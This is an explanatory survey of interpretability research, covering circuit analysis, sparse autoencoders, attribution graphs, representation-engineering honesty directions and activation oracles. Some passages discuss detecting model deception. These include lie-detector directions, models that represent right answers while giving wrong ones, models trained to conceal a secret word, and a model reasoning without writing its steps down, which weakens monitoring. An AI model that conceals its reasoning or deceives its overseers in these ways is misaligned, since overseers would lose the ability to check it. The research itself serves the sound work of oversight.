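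The organisers of BlackboxNLP (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability first among the workshop's topics. One of the few papers they chose for a talk, co-authored by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, presented a tool for finding circuits. The workshop also ran a competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), that used *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and causal variables in language models. The two groups now had at least one common way to compare their methods, and having one sooner might have prevented some of the earlier quarrels over baselines.

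Mechanistic researchers have also moved towards the NLP community. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that they had begun to submit to general machine-learning conferences but not to specialist NLP venues. This was slightly overstated, since Nanda and colleagues had published a paper at BlackboxNLP in 2023. Nanda and the other organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, invited any paper that improved researchers' ability to understand networks from their internal states. This is close to the broad technical definition and would include NLP researchers' work on probes.

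Researchers from both backgrounds now also write position papers and surveys together. Saphra, Wiegreffe and Mosbach wrote *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) with the safety researcher Fazl Barez and others. It calls for the whole field to judge its work by what people can do with it. Saphra also co-wrote the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., November 2026), which describes scattered communities that increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability" and counts work from as early as 1986 as part of that field's history. Two years earlier, Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned that the shared name hid a deep division and that researchers were still duplicating each other's work.

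Each community still has its own workshop. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that more than 600 people attended the 2025 mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for a third meeting at ICML in 2026, they planned the programme around a new debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

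## How does bottom-up reverse-engineering work?

Bottom-up researchers try to work out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. As Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note, Chris Olah compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those proposals. If a test fails, either the description or the division was wrong. By their definition, people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

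Bottom-up reverse-engineering starts from a model's smallest parts, although the questions people care about concern the whole model, such as whether it will ever lie. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) defends this choice with an example from vision. Someone who expects an image network to contain a detector for dog heads can train a probe on one of its layers, and the probe will probably work. But the layer may contain only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well, and the network may not combine them until the next layer. A researcher who starts from a plausible concept can therefore find evidence for it whether or not the network uses it. Claims about circuits are easier to check because, for a small enough circuit, they become questions of mathematics. Olah hoped that researchers could eventually break claims about whole models down into claims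 about circuits, but called the essay's ideas extremely speculative.

The programme assumes that networks contain features and that weights join them into circuits that people can understand. It also assumes, more tentatively, that the same features and circuits turn up in different networks, an assumption called universality. If universality holds, studying one model helps researchers understand the next. If it mostly fails, they will have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and hope that developers stop replacing them every year. Olah thought universality would hold to some extent, since many features recur across vision networks.

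### An induction head on "A B A B A"

The induction head is the standard example of a circuit in a language model. Understanding it requires knowing about the residual stream, the running list of numbers a transformer keeps for each word. Each layer's attention heads and its block of neurons, called an MLP, read from this list and add their results to it.

An attention head chooses which positions to read from and copies something from them. For the current position i it computes a query, and for each position j up to and including i it computes a key and a value. All three are lists of numbers. The better the query matches a key, the larger the share of attention that position gets. Leaving out a scaling constant, this is

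share of position j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ),

and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share.

To predict the letter that follows "A B A B A", the model uses two attention heads in different layers.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head looks one position back from every letter. At positions 2 and 4, which both hold "B", it records that the letter before was "A".
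2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query at position 5, the last "A". The query matches keys that carry the record "the letter before was A", so it matches positions 2 and 4.
3. If those two positions score 4 and the other three score 0, each of the two gets a share of e⁴ / (2e⁴ + 3), or about 0.49. Together they receive 97 percent of the attention.
4. The head copies the letter it finds there, "B", to position 5. This raises the score of "B" as the next letter.

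The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, because the induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head's output. The mechanism doesn't depend on particular tokens, so it can continue a sequence that never appeared in training. Researchers test for it by giving a model a sequence of random words, repeating the sequence, and checking whether a head attends to the word that followed the current word the first time and raises that word's score.

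This fits a definition that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka quote from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. Here the parts are two heads, the operations are copying and matching, and the organisation is the order of the layers. A list of the words that activate each head would describe only the parts. Olah reports that induction heads also have a larger-scale effect, producing a visible bump in the curve that tracks a model's prediction errors when they appear during training.

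### How much of the answer comes back

The France and Italy experiment described earlier showed whether a component matters to the answer. To measure how much it matters, researchers compare three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, the sentence about France. The second uses a corrupted prompt, the same sentence with "Italy" in place of "France". The third uses the corrupted prompt with one component's activations copied in from the clean run. For each run, researchers measure the logit difference, which is the gap between the raw scores (logits) that the model gives to "Paris" and "Rome". The numbers below are invented.

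| Run | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Corrupted, with one clean component | 13 | 11 | 2 |

The share of the effect that the component restores is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.

A result of 0 means that the component made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. The results for different components need not add up to 1. Suppose either of two heads can supply the country by itself, and the corrupted prompt names no country. Copying in either clean head alone restores the full answer. But corrupting either head alone in the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the country. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would conclude that neither head mattered.

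### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to explain how the model does this. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model scored the right name above the other one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

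The team started at the output and worked backwards. Ordinary patching mixes a head's direct effect on the answer with its effect through later heads, so they developed path patching, which changes a head's activations only along chosen routes. They corrupted the prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer.

A few heads in the last layers turned out to affect the answer directly. Three of these, the name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They then looked for whatever made the name movers prefer "Mary", and continued back in this way until they had seven kinds of head:

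| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | Looks back from the second "John" to the first and records where it was |
| Induction | Supplies the same position by matching "John" with the previous-token record |
| S-inhibition | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
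| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the regular name movers are missing |

The algorithm is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. The induction heads help supply that position. In "A B A B A" they copy the next letter, but here the model uses their output as a pointer to the repeated name. A head's usual function is therefore only a rough guide to its role in a new task.

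The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each head matters only at certain words, so the circuit covers just 1.1 percent of the pairs of head and word position. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, the model kept 87 percent of its logit difference. The circuit suggests that the model relies on spotting the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating the other name as well would confuse it. They added a middle sentence, "Mary had a good day", and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. When they added a sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4 percent. They conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

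Surprisingly, removing all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because eight other heads, the backup name movers, took over. Researchers call this self-repair, and it is a serious problem for any method that removes a part to see what it did. Removing the name movers makes them look almost irrelevant, even though the intact model relies mainly on them. Wang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts.

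To look for other spare heads, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting scores. If the circuit were complete, each removal should have affected both equally. It did when they removed heads at random or removed all the heads of one kind. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two scores 3.09 apart, compared with an original score of 3.56. These sets mixed heads of several kinds, and the researchers usually couldn't make sense of them.

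The team also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They left the MLPs intact in every experiment, so the 87 percent depends on parts of the network that nobody had explained. Without the MLPs after the first layer, the model fails at the task. The explanation covered only one type of sentence, in a model that was already small by 2022 standards. Arthur Conmy, a member of the team, later signed Google DeepMind's pragmatic statement.

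Researchers now use the circuit mainly to test other methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because its answers are easy to score and earlier work provides a comparison. The circuit is less suitable for testing whether AI agents can do interpretability research, because an agent that has read about it can describe it without discovering anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 gives a roughly correct outline of the circuit, refers to the "canonical heads" in the literature, and credits the discovery to Anthropic.

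### Why neurons looked like the wrong parts

Attention heads are large components that do different things in different contexts, and single neurons often respond to unrelated things, like the neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts. From about 2022, the leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons.

A small case shows how this is possible. Suppose a layer computes only two numbers but has to represent three countries. It can give each country a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

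France = (1, 0), Italy = (−0.5, 0.87), Spain = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the input concerns France alone, the activations are (1, 0). Reading along each direction, as described earlier, gives 1 for France and −0.5 for the other two, and a later neuron can replace the negative values with zero. The layer has stored three features in two dimensions without confusing them. If the input concerns both France and Italy, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for the two countries fall to 0.5 each. This interference does little harm if the countries rarely appear together, and most features are rare. A layer with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

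Superposition was a problem for circuit analysis because, if the hypothesis was right, the meaningful parts of the network were directions nobody had labelled, and each neuron was an uninformative mixture of them. In 2023, Olah described superposition as the main obstacle his team was trying to remove. He thought it also made larger patterns harder to find in language models than in vision models, where features often formed orderly families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles.

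### What a sparse autoencoder minimises

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations alone. It has a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has dimensions. For each list of activations x, it computes a strength fᵢ for every direction dᵢ, with most strengths equal to zero, and adds up the directions in those proportions to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to minimise

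‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and their reconstructions. With this term alone, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly using any directions, including the original neurons. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the strengths, which are never negative, so each feature the autoencoder uses increases the penalty. The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty is weighted. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

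Suppose a layer with two neurons often produces activations proportional to (3, 4). The autoencoder can reconstruct (3, 4) exactly by using a separate direction for each neuron, with strengths 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ. It can also learn the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and use it with strength 5, which reduces the penalty to 5λ. Training therefore favours a direction that matches the recurring pattern. However, the penalty also makes the learned strength slightly too small. If λ is 0.1, the best strength is 4.95 rather than 5, because the smaller penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error. Developers have since tried other penalties, including ones that level off for strong features.

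The formula doesn't require the features to make sense to people or to be the units the network computes with. A larger dictionary reduces the error but often splits a general feature into narrow ones. It can also leave holes in the general feature. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles because more specific features cover them. SAEs did poorly on some practical tasks, which contributed to the pragmatic turn of 2025. Anthropic's researchers still use and extend them. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a version that averages over a whole conversation turn.

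### Tracing a computation with attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al.), which presents attribution graphs, a method for tracing these connections.

They first replaced the SAE with a transcoder. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output, again using only a few features at a time, so it can stand in for the MLP. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. They put the transcoder in place of every MLP, which gave them a replacement model built from features that people can often label.

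The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they added a correction at every layer, called an error node, to make up the difference. They also fixed the attention shares at the values they had in the original model. With these changes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

effect of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t).

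If a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 3 to that feature's input. The "say Austin" feature becomes active if the sum of all such contributions passes its threshold. The graph of these effects can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, while the graph explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

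*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

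This is good evidence, because the graph predicted a specific new answer and the original model gave it. Predictions about arithmetic were less exact. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one route that worked out the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

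### How much the graphs account for

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples they published were among the successes.

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without corrections and checked whether it predicted the same next word as the original. For a small 18-layer model, it did so on half the test prompts, which were limited to cases where the original predicted the correct word but without great confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was 11.5 percent for this model and 21.7 percent for Haiku, even with 30 million features. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and on unusual prompts they can hide everything of interest.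 For example, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This is a problem for a safety tool, since attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose.

Even if the error were small, the transcoder could be producing the right output by a different mechanism. The team checked for this by changing features in both the replacement model and the original and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. In later layers, the two models diverged much more.

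Networks are hard to reverse-engineer partly because they spread features across layers as well as neurons. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. This made the graph much easier to read, but hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the original model contains that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

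The graphs also leave out attention, because the method fixes the attention shares in advance. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head should find the earlier "Aunt" and copy "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led the model to output "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that this could be seen as a step backwards, since earlier methods had explained the same behaviour. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War also failed to explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

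Even a perfect graph would explain only one word choice. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and each word becomes input for the words after it, so a full explanation would need thousands of connected graphs. Models also pick each word partly at random, so a second attempt at the same question might take a different route. People can read the written reasoning instead, but Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This was one reason Anthropic's team gave for working on tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

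Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free tools for making attribution graphs of models with public weights, so researchers outside Anthropic can use the method too. But Anthropic's team has since put more effort into methods that read out what a model is representing without tracing every step. One of these, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect later output, averaged over many positions in text, and uses this estimate to translate the activations into words. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a new version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was more reliable at finding the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example.

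### Back to neurons

In late 2026 Nick Cammarata, a founder of the circuits programme who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, questioned whether the programme had needed SAEs at all. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and, like much of the field, had accepted superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image network in which the cat-and-car neuron was found. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer had made sense, but 99 to 100 percent of them became easy to interpret when Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's design without changing its size or training data.

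A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), extended the argument to language models. It found that neurons were sparse, and that short descriptions could capture what they did and predict when they would fire. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the paper as finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent, and that most neurons had a single role. The post also pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results hold for those companies' unpublished designs.

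Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the evidence for that hypothesis is much stronger for the image network than for language models. The average error over ordinary text is a poor measure of rare behaviour, which is often what safety researchers are looking for. One neuron in the companion paper is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second role connected with tornadoes, which a summary based on typical text could easily miss. Still, if neurons are usable parts, researchers can study the network itself, without first training a second network that reproduces it with an error of 10 or 20 percent.

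## How does top-down work on representations differ?

Top-down researchers look for a pattern of activations that tracks a concept such as honesty, without asking which neurons or attention heads produce it. This is much quicker than tracing a circuit. In their 2023 paper on representation engineering, Zou and colleagues typically needed only 5 to 128 example texts to find a concept, and they could start with the large questions that bottom-up researchers hoped to reach eventually. But researchers learn little from such a pattern about how the network computes the concept.

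### From contrasting prompts to a direction

Zou and colleagues compared their procedure to a brain scan and called it linear artificial tomography. It has three steps.

1. **Design prompts that make the concept vary.** For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher shows the model a series of statements and asks each time how much truthfulness the statement contains. For a behaviour such as honesty, the researcher sets the same task twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest.
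2. **Record the activations.** For a concept, the researcher usually takes them from the last position in the prompt, where the model is about to answer. For a behaviour, the researcher takes them from every position in the response, because the model has to keep up its honesty or dishonesty with each new word.
3. **Find a direction that separates the activations.** Zou and colleagues mostly paired the activations, subtracted one from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences varied most. This method needs no labels, though they used some labelled examples to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

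The researcher can then read the concept by measuring how far a new activation lies along the direction, or control it by moving the activation.

### A worked example

A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract the average of one group of activations from the average of the other. Suppose a layer computes only two numbers. When a model has instructions to be honest, its activations on two questions are (5, 4) and (7, 6). When it has instructions to lie, they are (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (6, 5) and (2, 2), and the difference between them is (4, 3). This has length 5, so the direction, scaled to length 1, is

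d = (4, 3) / 5 = (0.8, 0.6).

Along this direction, the honest average scores 7.8 and the dishonest average 2.8, so a reasonable threshold is halfway between them, at 5.3. A new response with activations (3, 2) scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6, which counts as dishonest.

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of d to the activations h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αd.

With α = 5, the activations (3, 2) become (7, 5), which score 8.6. If this direction influences the model's answer, the answer should become more honest. A negative α should make it less honest. If α is too large, the model may produce nonsense.

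The researcher can also remove the direction by projection, which subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d = (3, 2) − 3.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.12, −0.16).

The new score is zero. If the model can still do everything it could do before, it probably didn't need the direction.

Zou and colleagues recommended testing a direction in all these ways, and also removing it and putting it back to see whether performance recovers. The tests can give conflicting results. They compared several ways of finding a direction for utility (how good a situation is for someone) in a 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, gave the most accurate readings, but steering with its direction had little or no effect on the model's output. The difference of averages did best across reading, steering and removal.

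### The results from 2023

The paper's best-known result is a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues tested two chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 in a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Their contrasting prompts were "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". They computed the fixed directions from an unrelated set of instructions, so that nothing from the test could influence them.

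| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Difference between the two prompts alone | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed direction (reading vector) | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Direction recomputed for each question (contrast vector) | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning towards steered activations | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The 18.1-point gain comes from the contrast vector method, in which the model processes each question under both prompts and the researcher adds the difference between the two sets of activations. This takes more than three times as much computation. A fixed direction, like the one in the worked example, gained only 6.5 points. Fine-tuning the model to produce steered activations by itself gained 11.6 points and required almost no extra computation when the model runs. Zou and colleagues reported that, unlike steering, telling the model to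 be more truthful did not raise its score.

They also compared reading a direction with few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved examples before it answers. They used the same number of examples to find a direction for correctness, then picked the answer that scored highest along it. Averaged over three sizes of LLaMA-2, accuracy was 59.2 percent with the direction and 48.4 percent with prompting on the science questions of OpenbookQA, and 60.3 and 49.5 percent on RACE, a reading test. On two of the other three tests, the direction's average advantage was less than two points. On one of these two, CommonsenseQA, the largest model did worse with the direction (75.1 percent) than with prompting (78.5 percent).

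Zou and colleagues concluded that models often represent the right answer while giving a wrong one, which they called dishonesty. On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 29.9 percent of the time, while a truthfulness direction read from its activations picked it 65.9 to 69.8 percent of the time. But when they asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer in words, its ratings picked the right one 59.2 percent of the time, so most of the gap came from how they asked the question. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the ratings did about as well as the direction.

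Much more capable models have since replaced these, so the scores are outdated. But the experiments showed that someone could find a usable direction for an abstract concept in an afternoon, without knowing anything about the circuits behind it.

### The argument against starting from mechanisms

Zou and colleagues also argued that mechanisms are a poor place to start. Their first premise is that complex systems have emergent properties, which by definition are not found in the parts, so a researcher who studies the parts one at a time will tend to miss these properties.

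Zou and colleagues' second premise is that representations deserve study at their own level. They wrote that representation engineering is no more applied mechanistic interpretability than biology is applied chemistry. Similarly, someone could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a program from its assembly code, but this is rarely a useful way to study either.

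The third premise, about control, is that changing a low-level mechanism often has diffuse and unexpected effects on the rest of the system. Safety engineers therefore commonly work from the top down, and Zou and colleagues thought people trying to make AI safe should too.

Zou and colleagues supported the argument with experiments in which researchers removed entire layers from a network and found that it still worked surprisingly well. The layers seem to refine a shared representation step by step, which they considered incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

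This last claim is too strong. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small also kept working when Wang and colleagues removed its main heads, and they explained why by finding the backup heads. Redundancy makes circuits harder to find, but it doesn't mean there are none. The second premise is more persuasive, although the comparison with software gives it limited support. Software certainly has a readable higher level, because programmers write in a high-level language and a compiler produces the assembly code. Neural networks aren't written that way, so there is no such guarantee for them. And a concept that seems natural to a researcher may not be one the network uses, as in Olah's example of the dog-head probe.

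The two camps' units are also more alike than the argument implies. An honesty vector is a direction, like most features in bottom-up work. A bottom-up researcher would then ask which earlier features produce it and which later ones it affects.

Zou and colleagues argued that working only from the bottom up was inadequate, but they didn't want researchers to stop studying mechanisms. They borrowed the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's image of building staircases between the levels.

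Two years later, one of them, Dan Hendrycks, was less conciliatory. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that people should assume for strategic purposes that the mechanistic approach will fail, and should spend less on it. They noted that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, whereas a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model would hardly need to be so large. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also compared the problem to weather forecasting, which meteorologists do without following every molecule.

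Hendrycks and Hiscott also listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointment, and described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". The list includes saliency maps, which are not mechanistic in Olah's sense, and omits the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published two months earlier. A stronger example on the list is a circuit in Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Google DeepMind spent months analysing it, but the explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. Other researchers were more positive about the field's record, including Potts, who wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that the number of success stories was rising fast.

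The objection about unusual cases also applies to the top-down approach. A single direction for honesty leaves out far more of a model than a circuit diagram does, so it should miss more unusual cases.

### A precedent in neuroscience

Zou and colleagues took their two camps from neuroscience, where David Barack and John Krakauer had described a similar division in 2021. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by following signals from neuron to neuron. Its supporters hope to explain thought the same way, through particular neurons and their connections. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network could compute through the joint activity of many units. Its supporters treat the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a space and explain thought by how that point moves.

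A standard experiment shows the difference. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which drift together to the left or right, and then looks in the direction of the drift. In the Sherringtonian explanation, neurons in one brain area respond to motion and pass signals to neurons in another area, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. However, many individual neurons in the second area don't add up evidence, and the running total appears only when researchers combine the neurons' activity. A Hopfieldian therefore describes the population's activity as moving through a space towards one choice or the other.

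Both sides agree that neurons have connections and that populations carry information, but they disagree about which should come first in an explanation. A Sherringtonian can accept the running total as long as the wiring accounts for it, while a Hopfieldian regards the wiring as a further detail. Each view also has awkward cases. For Hopfieldians, one is grid cells, single neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Hopfieldians have to say that these cells help to explain navigation only as members of a larger population.

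Zou and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian view had shown more promise for higher-level cognition and had no counterpart yet in machine learning. The second claim is odd, because their own review of earlier work cites many studies that used probes and concept directions. Neuroscientists still disputed the first. In August 2023, the organisers of the workshop *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* noted that the Hopfieldian approach had yet to account for different types of neuron, or for the circuits that give rise to its representational spaces. They left open whether the two views would merge, the Hopfieldian view would absorb the Sherringtonian one, or both would survive as complementary perspectives. Interpretability researchers had therefore borrowed a dispute that was still open in neuroscience, and could not appeal to that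 field to settle their own.

### Where directions fail

Like a probe, a direction can track an accidental pattern in the data. In the worked example, suppose the second number in each activation measures response length, and the honest responses happened to be longer. A long lie with activations (2, 7) then scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.8, which is above the threshold, so the detector would classify it as honest. Steering with the same direction would make answers longer as well as more honest.

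Zou and colleagues had this problem. Some runs in the few-shot comparison did much worse than average because the examples happened to share a superficial feature, which the method picked up instead of correctness. Their lie detector responded when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying. Their immorality detector responded to the phrase "use the gun" in a harmless answer. They acknowledged that this detector might not reliably track intent.

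The effects of steering also varied with the model and with whether it strengthened or weakened a tendency. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues used directions for immorality and power-seeking to fine-tune models towards or away from these tendencies, then had them play 30 text-based games that scored both. Steering the 13-billion-parameter model away from them lowered its power score from 105.4 to 99.9 and its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4, without any loss of game reward. Steering it towards them had little effect, raising its power score by only 0.1. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering towards them raised the immorality score from 100.2 to 110.0, but the average reward fell from 19.5 to 16.8.

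These methods assume that the network represents a concept as a direction. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, distinguish a weak version of this assumption, that some features are directions, from a strong one, that all of them are. They find much better support for the weak version. Probes for truth, for example, have had trouble generalising to new kinds of statement. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues also warn that, because of superposition, changing one concept can disturb others, and several changes at once may strengthen or cancel each other. Zou and colleagues had criticised low-level changes for similarly diffuse effects.

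If adding a vector reliably makes a model more honest, the vector affects something that matters for honesty. But a researcher still doesn't know what normally produces that representation, or when another part of the network will override it. An attribution graph can sometimes show what produces a representation, as it did for the Texas features in the Dallas example.

Zou and colleagues can reply that a direction is unlikely to be just a correlate if it passes tests of reading, steering and removal, and that better-designed prompts would reduce the confounds. A lie detector that nobody can explain may still, like a probe, be good enough to give a warning.

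### Working at several levels

A more ambitious reply is that the two camps are answering different questions. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) proposed organising interpretability around the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which they illustrate with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds up prices. At the algorithmic level, it represents the prices in some numeral system and carries digits by some procedure. At the level of implementation, it does this with gears or silicon. A description at one level can't replace descriptions at the others, but each limits what the others can be.

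They applied the scheme to deception in AI models:

| Level | Questions about deception |
|---|---|
| Computational | What counts as deception in a model, and which inputs and internal states determine whether it lies? |
| Algorithmic | How does the model represent the truth and the intention to deceive, and how do these combine to produce an answer? |
| Implementation | Which circuits carry this out, and are they in one place or spread through the network? |

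In this scheme, an honesty vector belongs mainly to the algorithmic level and a circuit to the implementation level. He and colleagues thought most interpretability research had concentrated on implementation and that both camps had neglected the computational level. This observation is useful because a lie detector can't be better than its designers' definition of a lie. But the scheme doesn't determine which level researchers should prioritize for time and funding, which is what Hendrycks and Hiscott were arguing about.

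### Putting activations into words

In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed methods that train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, without needing a separate direction for each concept. These methods are top-down because they describe a whole activation in terms of human concepts without tracing the parts that produced it.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built models that answer questions about activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains some placeholder words and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. In each example, the oracle had to answer a question about a hidden instruction that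 the model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or guess the words just before or after the recorded passage.

They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent. Another test used models that had learned facts about fictional people, such as their favourite food. The oracle received activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name, and got about 14 percent of the facts right for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5.

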